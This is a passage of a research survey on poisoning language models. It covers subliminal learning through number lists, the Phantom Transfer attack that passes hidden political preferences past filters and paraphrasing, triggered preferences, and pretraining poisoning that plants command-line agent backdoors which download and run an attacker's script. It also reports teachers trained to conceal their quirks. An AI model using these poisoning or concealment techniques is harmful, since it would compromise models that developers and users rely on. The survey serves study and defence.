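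Clarke and colleagues confirmed in November 2026 that archaic bird names alone have little effect on small models. After training on 600 archaic examples labelled as coming from Michael, the models showed a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to him. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma-3-4b but stayed low for everyone else. General instruction data did not have this effect.

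Those rates are probably too high because the model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 Gemma answers that this model had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. If the same share applied here, Gemma's true rate would be closer to 43%. That is still a large effect from examples that seemed almost harmless individually, so adding benign data isn't a reliable remedy. However, an outside attacker can't count on a developer to supply 20,000 matching questions about birds.

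A developer could also try to train the model to resist all personas. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, a June 2026 study, trained Gemma 2 27B on 200 pairs of examples built around the Hitler facts. When the prompt contained 32 facts about a persona, one version of the training reduced the rate at which the model adopted that identity to 0% across 44 personas. Training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well, so the model had apparently learned to ignore biographical hints in general. It also stopped adopting benign personas, which a developer might want to keep. The facts were always in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would prevent or remove a persona created by fine-tuning.

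Betley and colleagues expect inoculation prompting to help as well, but a developer would have to know which persona to describe in the prompt. If the developer knew that, removing the 90 examples would be simpler.

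## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, the training data has no visible connection with the trait that the student acquires. Reading more of the data therefore doesn't reveal the trait, whereas a reader who saw enough of the Hitler facts together could have identified him. The frame is usually a system prompt that only the teacher saw.

### Numbers from a model that loves owls

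Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in July 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following April. In their original owl experiment, a student model learned from number lists written by a teacher model that had been told to love owls. Both models were GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, and the researchers discarded any list that contained anything but numbers. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment, the rise was only 15 percentage points.

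Code and written reasoning about maths problems also transmitted preferences, though the effect was strongest with numbers. Teacher models fine-tuned to have a preference transmitted it about as well as those prompted to have it.

Cloud and colleagues then used a teacher they had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. The student still gave harmful answers, even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open models, using a system prompt to make the teacher malicious. The student gave misaligned answers 29.55% of the time. A penalty that kept the student from drifting towards the trait during training cut this to 6.45%, so most of the misalignment seems to have come from that drift. However, the resulting model isn't well hidden, even though the data may be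 clean, because a developer would easily notice a rate of 30%.

### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why almost any output might do. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same parameters, and that a small change Δ gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by *J*Δ. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument, a student that learns to match the teacher's outputs takes a first step of

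δ = η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction:

Δ · δ = η |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss, such as the loss on answers that praise owls, then Δ points opposite to the gradient of that loss. A student that moves even partly along Δ therefore lowers the same loss. The argument holds whatever the inputs are about, so removing every mention of owls doesn't help.

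The proof assumes that the two models start from identical parameters, that the teacher's parameters have since changed only slightly, and that the student takes one small step of plain gradient descent towards the teacher's full outputs. In the experiments on language models, usually only the first assumption holds. The student takes many steps, often with the Adam optimizer, and trains only on the tokens sampled from the teacher, not on the probabilities of the other tokens. In the owl experiment, a prompt created the teacher's preference without changing its parameters, so Δ is zero and the theorem strictly doesn't apply.

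The theorem also allows the student to learn nothing, if *J*Δ is zero. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that a small step on any teacher output necessarily moves the student towards the teacher, which is not true in this case. Zhang and Chen came close to it with small networks that classified both handwritten digits and clothes. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student only on the teacher's outputs for digits. In a narrow, simple network, the student made the clothing error about 41% as often as the teacher. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, the student hardly ever made the error.

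Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the one-step result holds over many steps. They trained a teacher model to recognize handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting parameters to copy only three extra outputs of the teacher, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

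On 78% of training steps, the student's update also tended to improve its digit reading. The average cosine between the gradient for copying the spare outputs and the gradient for reading digits was only 0.0075. But when the researchers removed the overlapping part from the updates, digit-reading accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. A small bias in each step can therefore build up into a trait, at least when the student can match the teacher's exact outputs.

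### What the deleted prompt leaves behind

Liu and colleagues offer an argument that does cover prompted teachers. For each answer *r*, they compare its probability with and without the prompt that created the trait:

gap(*r*) = log P(*r* | trait prompt) − log P(*r* | neutral prompt)

The average of this gap over the answers the teacher writes under the trait prompt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. This divergence is positive whenever the prompt changes the answers at all, so a student trained without the prompt can lower its loss by acting as if the prompt were there.

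Suppose the gap averages 0.01 per token and each list has 30 tokens. A typical list is then only about 1.35 times as likely under the owl prompt as under a neutral one, so no reviewer could tell which prompt produced it. Over 10,000 lists, however, the gaps add up to 3,000. Liu and colleagues saw this kind of accumulation. A single example's gap hardly predicted the effect of training on it, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they grouped examples by gap and trained on each group for 200 steps, the gap's correlation with the student's drift rose to 0.77 to 0.85.

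Only some of the tokens in the training data transmit the trait. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, compared teachers that had different favourite animals. The teachers would have chosen different tokens at about 5–18% of positions. Training on these "divergence tokens" alone transmitted the preference, while training on all the others transmitted little or nothing. Fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough to transmit the preference.

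Another explanation is token entanglement. A language model's final layer has far fewer dimensions than the model has tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, possibly including certain numbers. Training on those numbers might then make "owl" more likely.

Such links exist but probably explain little of the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) cite Schrodi and colleagues' finding that preferences still pass to the student after the entangled numbers are removed from the data. They add that a student that has learned to love cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, as it might if training had only made the word more likely. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that entanglement has a small causal effect when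 the trait is a favourite number. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026), the similarity between the output vectors of animals and numbers predicted the behaviour of an untrained Llama less well at 70 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.108) than at 8 billion (0.188).

It is also unclear how much the transfer depends on the order of the numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's lists with random ones that kept only how often each number came first. In Pythia, a family of small open models, these lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In OLMo, another family, they produced 5–36%, and earlier work on chat models found almost none.

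Blank and colleagues give the most complete account of how the prompt's effect reaches the student. They found that a prompt about loving cats does much the same as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. Removing this vector while the prompted teacher was writing almost eliminated transmission, and adding it without the prompt was enough to transmit the preference. The student learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along it removed more than half of the trait. The vector's effect on the untrained model also predicted how strongly the student would acquire the preference. Across 16 animals, the correlation was 0.75, and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer.

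### Why a shared base matters

Models trained separately usually represent the same idea in different internal directions, so a small change that represents "owl" in one may mean nothing in another. Blank and colleagues tested this by measuring whether a model's own vector for a trait helped it predict another model's output. Qwen's vectors lowered its loss on number lists from a Qwen teacher with the same trait, but OLMo's vectors raised OLMo's loss on those lists.

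Tang and colleagues measured how much the two models have to share. They used small models whose developers had repeated pretraining with different random starting parameters or with altered training data. Pythia's developers changed the order of the data, and OLMo's changed the collection of text. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control student did, and those students' median gain in percentage points.

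| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: students above all controls | Median gain | OLMo: students above all controls | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

A teacher and student therefore don't need a shared starting point for traits to transfer, but transfer is weak unless they share the same finished base model. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain was even smaller.

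Differences that arise after pretraining matter much less. Cloud and colleagues found transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share an initialization but had different later training. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found the same with more complex traits. Their teachers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had hidden quirks, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to admit them. The researchers trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary chat requests, then asked them about their goals. The highest rate of admitting the quirk averaged 65% for students built on the same model, 63% for students built on Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same pretrained base, and 18% for students built on the separately pretrained 8B model.

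These results concern traits that a reader can't detect in the training data. Some preferences do pass between model families through ordinary prose, which can contain more hints of them from the teacher model.

Cloud and colleagues also put the teacher's data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, and the model didn't pick up the trait. The Hitler facts did work in a prompt, but the number lists contain nothing for a model to understand. If the trait depends on thousands of tiny changes to the parameters, a prompt can't reproduce it, because a prompt doesn't change the parameters. A developer therefore can't screen a dataset by showing samples to a model and watching for a change.

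### How easily the transfer fails

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the student's preference can depend on its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The rate was about 13% with no system prompt and about 1% with Qwen's default prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 8.9%.

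The system prompt had become a trigger, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment. The prompt had some effect on its own, since students trained under other prompts mentioned wolves up to 20% of the time when they received it, but training under it added nearly 80 percentage points. This would help an attacker if the victim used the same system prompt for training and deployment, but the planted preference would mostly disappear if the victim changed the prompt.

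A second limit concerns the fine-tuning method. LoRA saves compute by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, transfer peaked at a medium number of added parameters and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, or with plain gradient descent in place of the Adam optimizer. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a Pythia model using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together, so neither LoRA nor Adam is essential, though they may make the effect easier to produce.

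Rewording the data is the obvious defence, but its success depends on which model does the rewording and which part of the data it rewords. Schrodi and colleagues reported that paraphrasing the requests in the training data mostly suppressed the transfer, even when the biased teacher did the paraphrasing. Later tests of paraphrasing were less encouraging. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) still found transfer in many settings when the data consisted of maths reasoning. Prasanna and colleagues passed an animal preference from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student through chat and maths answers. Paraphrasing the requests reduced the preference only from 34% to 22%. Having the student's original model rewrite the answers instead reduced it to 5%, but also removed much of the benefit of training. The student's accuracy on maths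 problems was 53%, compared with 77% after training on the original answers.

The rewriting has to come from a model without the trait. In Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the biased teacher only paraphrased sentences the researchers supplied, and a judge model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher still chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was smaller for eagles, slight for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls.

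Schrodi and colleagues also mixed data from two teachers with the same favourite animal, one Qwen and one Gemma, and this again mostly stopped the transfer. The result fits the vector account, since each model's traces would be noise to a student built on the other. It also suggests that an attacker who supplies only one of a developer's several data sources would find it harder to pass on a trait this way.

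Even without a defence, results vary widely. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained five open models on number lists, and the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal ranged from about 9 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B to none in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Some preferences appeared partway through training and then faded. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, so an attacker can't be sure of implanting the intended one.

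### Is there a threshold?

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) tried to measure how much data it takes to pass on a harmful trait. They made one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so sycophantic that it agreed with users' false statements over 90% of the time. They then fine-tuned a well-behaved copy on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences generated by the sycophantic one. At about 250 sequences, the second copy's sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and it stayed near that level with more data. The researchers call this a sharp phase transition.

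The evidence for it is weak. A small sentence-similarity model scored the answers, and such a model can rate two replies about the same false claim as similar even if one agrees with the claim and the other doesn't. Training on numbers also damaged GPT-2 in general. Nearly all the students, including controls trained on numbers from the unmodified GPT-2, lost about a quarter of their performance on a reasoning benchmark.

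The amount of data needed to pass on a trait also depends on the training method. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. Training on a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as training on 20,000. A developer shouldn't treat 250 examples, or any other fixed number, as a safe limit.

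### Who could control the teacher?

An attacker needs a teacher that shares the victim's base model, but getting one may not take an insider if that model is widely available. A system prompt is enough to create the teacher, so anyone with access to GPT-4.1 could generate a biased dataset, publish it as ordinary synthetic data, and wait for someone to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on it. The same applies to popular open models, where an attacker could also publish a fine-tuned version and hope that others use it to generate training data for models with the same base.

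An attacker with access to the teacher's internals could also bias it with a specially trained vector. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that this transmits the trait more strongly than prompting the teacher does. The framing of the teacher's own training documents also affects transmission. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it, varying only where and how it was stated. Teachers with about the same preference passed it on to very different degrees, depending on whether the statement came at the start or the end of each document. Testing how strongly a teacher shows a trait therefore doesn't reveal how strongly it will transmit it.

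Unlike ordinary poisoning, this method gets past any filter that looks for bad content. In on-policy distillation, there is no teacher-written text to filter. But the method gives the attacker less control. In the main experiments, all the training data came from the biased teacher, and most of the traits were simple preferences. The attacker also has to guess the base model, and usually the system prompt.

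An attacker who can only choose among existing examples can still pass on traits, and this method doesn't require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how 25,000 pairs selected from a public preference dataset made several different models more sycophantic or misaligned.

Distillation between successive models matters more as a way to spread an existing compromise. Egan and colleagues note that developers use distillation to carry capabilities from one generation to the next. If a company builds several releases on one pretrained base, a trait that an attacker planted in the first could reach later ones through generated data that passes every content filter. Pretraining a new base would remove most of that risk. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly.

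The spread might also expose the attack. When questioned directly, Prasanna and colleagues' original teachers, which were trained to conceal their quirks, admitted them only 22% of the time, while their students admitted them 65% of the time. Removing the training examples that visibly showed a quirk made no significant difference. The students apparently learned about the quirk more readily than they learned to hide it. But this may not hold for every method of concealment. When the teachers learned to hide their quirks through a different kind of training, their students admitted them only 7% of the time.

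## Phantom Transfer: hidden preferences that cross between models

Subliminal learning usually requires the attacker's teacher model to share the victim's base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without a shared base model. The teacher answers everyday questions in ordinary language instead of listing numbers, and students from other model families acquire its preference. Ordinary language can convey meaning to any model or person, so the attacker has to keep the preference faint enough for filters to miss.

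### Short answers from a biased teacher

The researchers took 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset. They gave a teacher model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, a hidden system prompt to admire Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom, and asked it to answer each instruction in as few words as possible. Asking for brevity gave the dataset an innocent purpose and left the teacher little room to show its preference.

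The researchers then removed visible traces of each target. They filtered out direct and indirect references using a list of about 100 patterns per target. They then told GPT-5.1-mini the target and the method, had it rate every remaining example three times, and discarded any example with a rating above zero. The examples that remained looked like material for teaching a model to be concise. One from a pro-UK dataset converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and another explains in three words what an API is.

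The researchers trained four student models on these answers without the system prompt, then asked each one roughly 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often each student named the target.

| Target | Teacher | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Gemma-3 | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
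| Reagan | Gemma-3 | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Stalin | Gemma-3 | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| UK | Gemma-3 | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| UK | GPT-4.1 | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

On average, students named the target 51% of the time after training on Gemma's data and 37% after training on GPT-4.1's. When the same teachers answered without the hidden prompt, no student trained on their answers named a target more than 2% of the time. The theorem on shared initialization can't explain the transfer between Gemma and GPT-4.1, because the two models have different starting parameters.

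Sharing a base model with the teacher may still help a student acquire its preferences. When trained on answers from GPT-4.1, a GPT-4.1 student named the target at least 90% of the time for Catholicism, Reagan and the UK, while the other students ranged from 10 to 68% on the same data. Gemma had no such advantage, since both GPT students acquired preferences from its answers at least as well, on average, as Gemma did.

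GPT-4.1 failed as a pro-Stalin teacher. After training on its answers, GPT-4.1 Mini named Stalin as its *least* favourite leader 61% of the time, compared with 9% after training on clean data. Draganov and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently aligned model may refuse to play such a character. An attacker could get around this by using a different teacher, since training on Gemma's answers gave GPT-4.1 Mini a strong preference for Stalin.

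Transfer to three other students was just as uneven. After training on 20,000 of Gemma-3's answers, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism 12%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 74% for Reagan and 40% for Catholicism. Gemma-4-12B, a newer model from the teacher's developer, reached 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism. The clean controls all scored zero.

Students also tended to name something closely related to the target instead of the target itself. Counting related answers, such as Christianity or Eastern Orthodoxy for Catholicism, raised OLMo-2's rate on Gemma's data from 42% to 92%. GPT-4.1 named Stalin 16% of the time, but Stalin or another Soviet or Russian leader 47% of the time. Zhao and Zhong found that in subliminal learning, related traits often gained more than the teacher's own trait.

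### Which preferences transfer

To test how much the choice of target matters, the researchers had GPT-4.1 Mini write a dataset favouring each of 30 public figures, then trained three sizes of Gemma-3 on each dataset. The share of answers naming the figure rose by more than 10 percentage points for five of the 30 in the smallest model, six in the middle one and ten in the largest. Preferences for Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela transferred well to all three models, while those for Angela Merkel, George Orwell and Al Capone did not transfer well to any. A preference was somewhat more likely to transfer if the model already favoured that person.

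This test counts only the one person a student names, so it would miss a student that came to like Merkel more but still named someone else. But the result suggests that an attacker can't use this method to promote just anyone.

The main experiments measured only stated favourites. They don't show that a pro-Reagan student model would slant a news summary or give worse advice, and none of them planted a harmful action such as writing insecure code. In the closest extension, Llama-3.1-8B learned to make claims about itself. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers, it claimed to be conscious 56% of the time, compared with 16% after training on clean answers. With a different poisoned dataset, it claimed to be smarter than other models or people 100% of the time, compared with 10% after clean training.

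Poisoned students did worse on a general test too, which might give the attack away. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, after training on Gemma's clean answers, but 23 to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. Gemma-3 scored 43% after the clean answers and 9 to 27% after the poisoned ones. GPT-4.1's poisoned answers usually lowered scores less. A developer might blame a low score on the training for brevity, but would probably investigate a drop this large.

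### Filters that caught other attacks

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 treatments of the poisoned data before training:

- deleting a random tenth of the examples, as a control
- two filters for unusually frequent words, one of which compared the data with clean answers from the same teacher
- two versions of a GPT-5.1-mini judge, one that first searched 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and one that knew the target, the teacher and the method
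- having GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every answer
- four statistical methods that look for odd groups or outliers among numerical representations of the examples
- a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets

They first checked some of these on published attacks. The uninformed word filter and judge each found every example in a backdoor dataset that used an invented word as its trigger. The informed judge found all the Hitler facts and Israeli dishes from Betley and colleagues' experiments, while the informed word filter found the Hitler facts but none of the dishes. A GPT-5 judge with the codebook removed all 1,035 coded examples, and no clean ones, from each of two attacks that hide the answers to multiple-choice questions in harmless replies.

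No word filter or judge flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer data. The uninformed versions flagged 4 to 8% of *clean* data, so they were hardly detecting the poison. The table shows how often students named the target after training on Gemma's data, averaged across the four students and four targets.

| Treatment of the data | Named the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion | 56% |
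| Word filter, uninformed | 52% |
| Word filter, informed | 53% |
| Judge, uninformed | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

The researchers tested the other five treatments only on GPT-4.1 Mini. After the four statistical methods, it still named the targets 30 to 82% of the time. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the model still named the other targets 34 to 56% of the time.

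Individual results are noisy because each comes from one training run and about 50 answers. For example, OLMo-2 named Stalin 2% of the time with no treatment and 35% after the random deletion, even though the deletion is very unlikely to have strengthened the poison. The averages are more reliable, and they show that paraphrasing had a real effect but fell far short of removing the preferences. Draganov and colleagues call its reductions marginal, but it cut the average by nearly a third, and in GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the rate for Reagan from 76% to 24%.

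The design was also hard on any defence that works by deleting examples, because the main datasets were wholly poisoned. If a share *p* of a dataset is poisoned, and a filter removes a fraction *f* of the poisoned examples and *g* of the clean ones, the poisoned share becomes

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

When *p* is 1, the poisoned share stays at 1 however large *f* is, unless the filter deletes everything. When half the data is poisoned, a filter that removes 80% of the poison and 10% of the clean data lowers the share to 18%. The judges would have achieved little even on that mix, because they flagged poisoned and clean data at about the same rate. A classifier with some ability to tell the two apart might have done much better on mixed data than it did here.

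### Why the share matters more than the number

In this attack, the share of poisoned examples seems to determine the result. The researchers trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of pro-Catholic and clean answers. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, both 40% poisoned. In some other attacks, the absolute number of poisoned documents matters instead.

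A commenter on the researchers' follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), offers a plausible explanation. Those other attacks use a rare trigger, and clean examples don't weaken it because they never contain it. Phantom Transfer tries to change a general attitude, so every clean example gives the model an answer that lacks that attitude.

A rough model makes the difference clearer. Suppose each poisoned example strengthens the preference by *a*, and each clean one weakens it by *b* times its current strength *s*. Training settles where the two effects balance:

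*s* = (*a*/*b*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

This formula depends only on the share *p*, so the two mixtures above, both 40% poisoned, give the same result. With a share of 1%, the preference would be about one sixty-sixth as strong. If the trigger is rare, *b* is close to zero, so training never reaches the balance and each further poisoned example adds to the effect. The model assumes that training lasts long enough to reach the balance, and nobody has fitted it to data.

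If that is roughly right, Phantom Transfer suits an attacker who supplies most of a fine-tuning dataset and is nearly useless to one who adds a few pages to a huge collection. A developer could weaken the attack by adding clean data, but would need a lot of it from a source they trust. Adding a second source may not be enough if the attacker controls both. GPT-4.1 Mini still named the target 22 to 44% of the time when half of its training answers came from a biased Gemma and half from a GPT-4.1 with the same bias. In contrast, mixing teachers had mostly stopped the transfer through number lists.

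The preference also transfers better through answers to open-ended instructions. GPT-5.1-mini scored each instruction by how many different answers would be acceptable. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to the most open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open-ended instructions, the rate stayed below 20%. An open-ended instruction gives the teacher more choices, and each choice can reflect its preference.

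Poisoned answers to closed questions, such as who wrote a certain book, still helped the attack. Mixing them with poisoned answers to open questions worked much better than mixing those same open answers with clean ones. The closed answers may carry some of the preference themselves, or they may only replace clean answers that would have weakened it.

### The victim's training settings

The same dataset can have a strong or weak effect depending on how the victim model is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma-3 model on the pro-Catholic data that Draganov and colleagues had released. When they used LoRA with very few added parameters, the model named Catholicism 53–54% of the time. The rate fell to 26% with many more added parameters and to 14% with full fine-tuning.

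A penalty on large parameter changes raised the 26% to 52%. This is surprising because developers use such penalties to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Feng and colleagues suggest that a liking for one thing is a simple change to a model. A constrained student has less room to fit the data by memorizing individual answers, so it has to find a simple change that explains many of them.

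They found the same pattern with number lists, which revises Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, transfer was strongest with the fewest added parameters. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference, but it needed far more data. Transfer was strong at 500,000 lists.

Draganov and colleagues trained their open student models using LoRA with few added parameters, which is close to the best case for the attacker. A company that fully fine-tunes its model might see a much weaker effect, though LoRA training is very common.

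### A preference with a trigger

If a model always favors Reagan, it is easy to find out by asking it. Draganov and colleagues therefore made a version in which a preference for Catholicism depends on whether the user mentions Reagan. Half of the training data for this version was clean.

All four students named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned the United States. Both cues drew that answer more often than an unrelated word, such as jazz, or no cue. The pattern persisted despite the informed judge and paraphrasing. Direct questioning had exposed the untriggered preference but was much less likely to raise suspicion of the triggered one.

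The trigger is a subject rather than an exact phrase, so related questions partly set it off, which is a weakness for an attacker. An attacker also can't pair cues and preferences freely. When the researchers tried to make Catholicism trigger a preference for Reagan, the result was much weaker. They also compared cues only within the poisoned students, so some of the increase might also appear when an untouched model answers a question about religion that mentions Reagan, although a large effect of that kind seems unlikely.

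Number lists can also pass on a behavior that depends on a trigger, at least between models with the same base. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token of about 90,000 number lists. Students trained with LoRA also answered in French when a question contained a woman's name, but almost never when it contained a man's name or no name. Students trained with full fine-tuning didn't learn the behavior at all.

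### Truly hidden, or only faint?

When Draganov and colleagues first described the attack, readers objected that the data still contained hints. The pro-Stalin answers, for instance, often used the phrase "forging ahead". In a follow-up post, the researchers argued that the defence tests rule out the obvious explanations. If a few revealing examples carried the preference, the informed judge should have removed it, and if particular wordings carried it, paraphrasing should have. Neither did, so the researchers concluded that they didn't know what in the data carried the preference.

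But a judge can only remove the hints it detects. The classifier shows that single answers contain more information than the judge found. It had to assign each short answer to one of five sources (clean or one of the four targets) and was right 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too unreliable for filtering single answers but quite informative about a whole dataset. Suppose it labelled 400 of 1,000 answers in a pro-UK dataset as pro-UK, and 150 of 1,000 in a clean one. Chance would typically shift these counts by only about 15.

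Feng and colleagues found more direct evidence of leftover meaning. They listed words that suggest Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about one example in 200. Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the original judge's instructions, rejected about half of those examples and 2% of the rest. When they regenerated the dataset and filtered it with Gemini, the student named Catholicism about half as often. This was a single run, but it suggests that a small number of examples caused much of the transfer. They also report that in follow-up studies by other researchers, people and models could often identify the preference by reading the data.

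Paraphrasing may fail because the hint is often in the content of the teacher's answers. When asked for two liquids, the pro-UK teacher answered tea and rain. The informed judge caught that example, but a paraphrase would still mention tea and rain. Draganov and colleagues similarly hypothesize that models learn common associations in pretraining, so subtle choices of wording and framing point to the same target in all of them. This would explain why the preference crosses between model families and why open questions transmit it best.

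Number lists, by contrast, have almost no meaning for another model to learn from. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent.

One result doesn't fit the idea that faint meaning is enough to transfer a preference, since obvious meaning should then work better. The researchers pushed a small Gemma teacher towards each target by adding a vector to its internal activity, and left the openly religious or authoritarian answers unfiltered. Even counting related answers, students named the target less than 20% of the time in most settings and never more than 26%. Perhaps a student can fit such answers by learning to write about God, without acquiring a favourite religion. The way the vector was made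 may also be to blame, since Blank and colleagues did transmit preferences with vectors.

In principle, a defender could identify the deleted prompt from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* proves that, with enough unfiltered answers, the system prompt that produced them makes them more probable under the original teacher than any other prompt does. The proof covers an ideal case, whereas Phantom Transfer filters its answers and a defender may not know which model wrote them.

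Hidden preferences are much easier to identify with a description of the attack. One reader gave Claude Opus 4.5 such a description with the targets blacked out, along with about 1,000 examples from each of five early datasets. Claude correctly named the UK and New York and guessed Russia for Stalin, but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had earlier given Claude the UK, New York and Stalin datasets and told it only that the data might be poisoned. It recognized the pro-Stalin data as pro-Russian, but thought the New York data encouraged made-up answers and the UK data weakened the model's design skills.

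## Poisoned web text that plants backdoors in agents

Phantom Transfer requires the attacker to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset. Most outsiders can only publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them for pretraining. Their pages would then be a tiny share of the text, and the model would go through several more stages of training before anyone used it. In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive both the dilution and the later training. They also compared two ways of framing the same poison, stating the planted rule as a fact and showing the behaviour in a dialogue.

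### From a web page to a command line

The researchers studied command-line agents, whose output runs as commands on the user's computer. The planted behaviour was to output a single fixed command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can change what the backdoor does at any time by replacing the script, without modifying the model again.

They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. Their imagined attacker knows nothing about the model, its later training or the format of its conversations. The later training used only clean data and had three stages:

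- fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples of command-line work, general requests and safe answers to harmful requests
- preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks

They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to put where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths come up in that company's ordinary work, so the attacker doesn't have to supply the trigger.

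### Stating a rule or showing it

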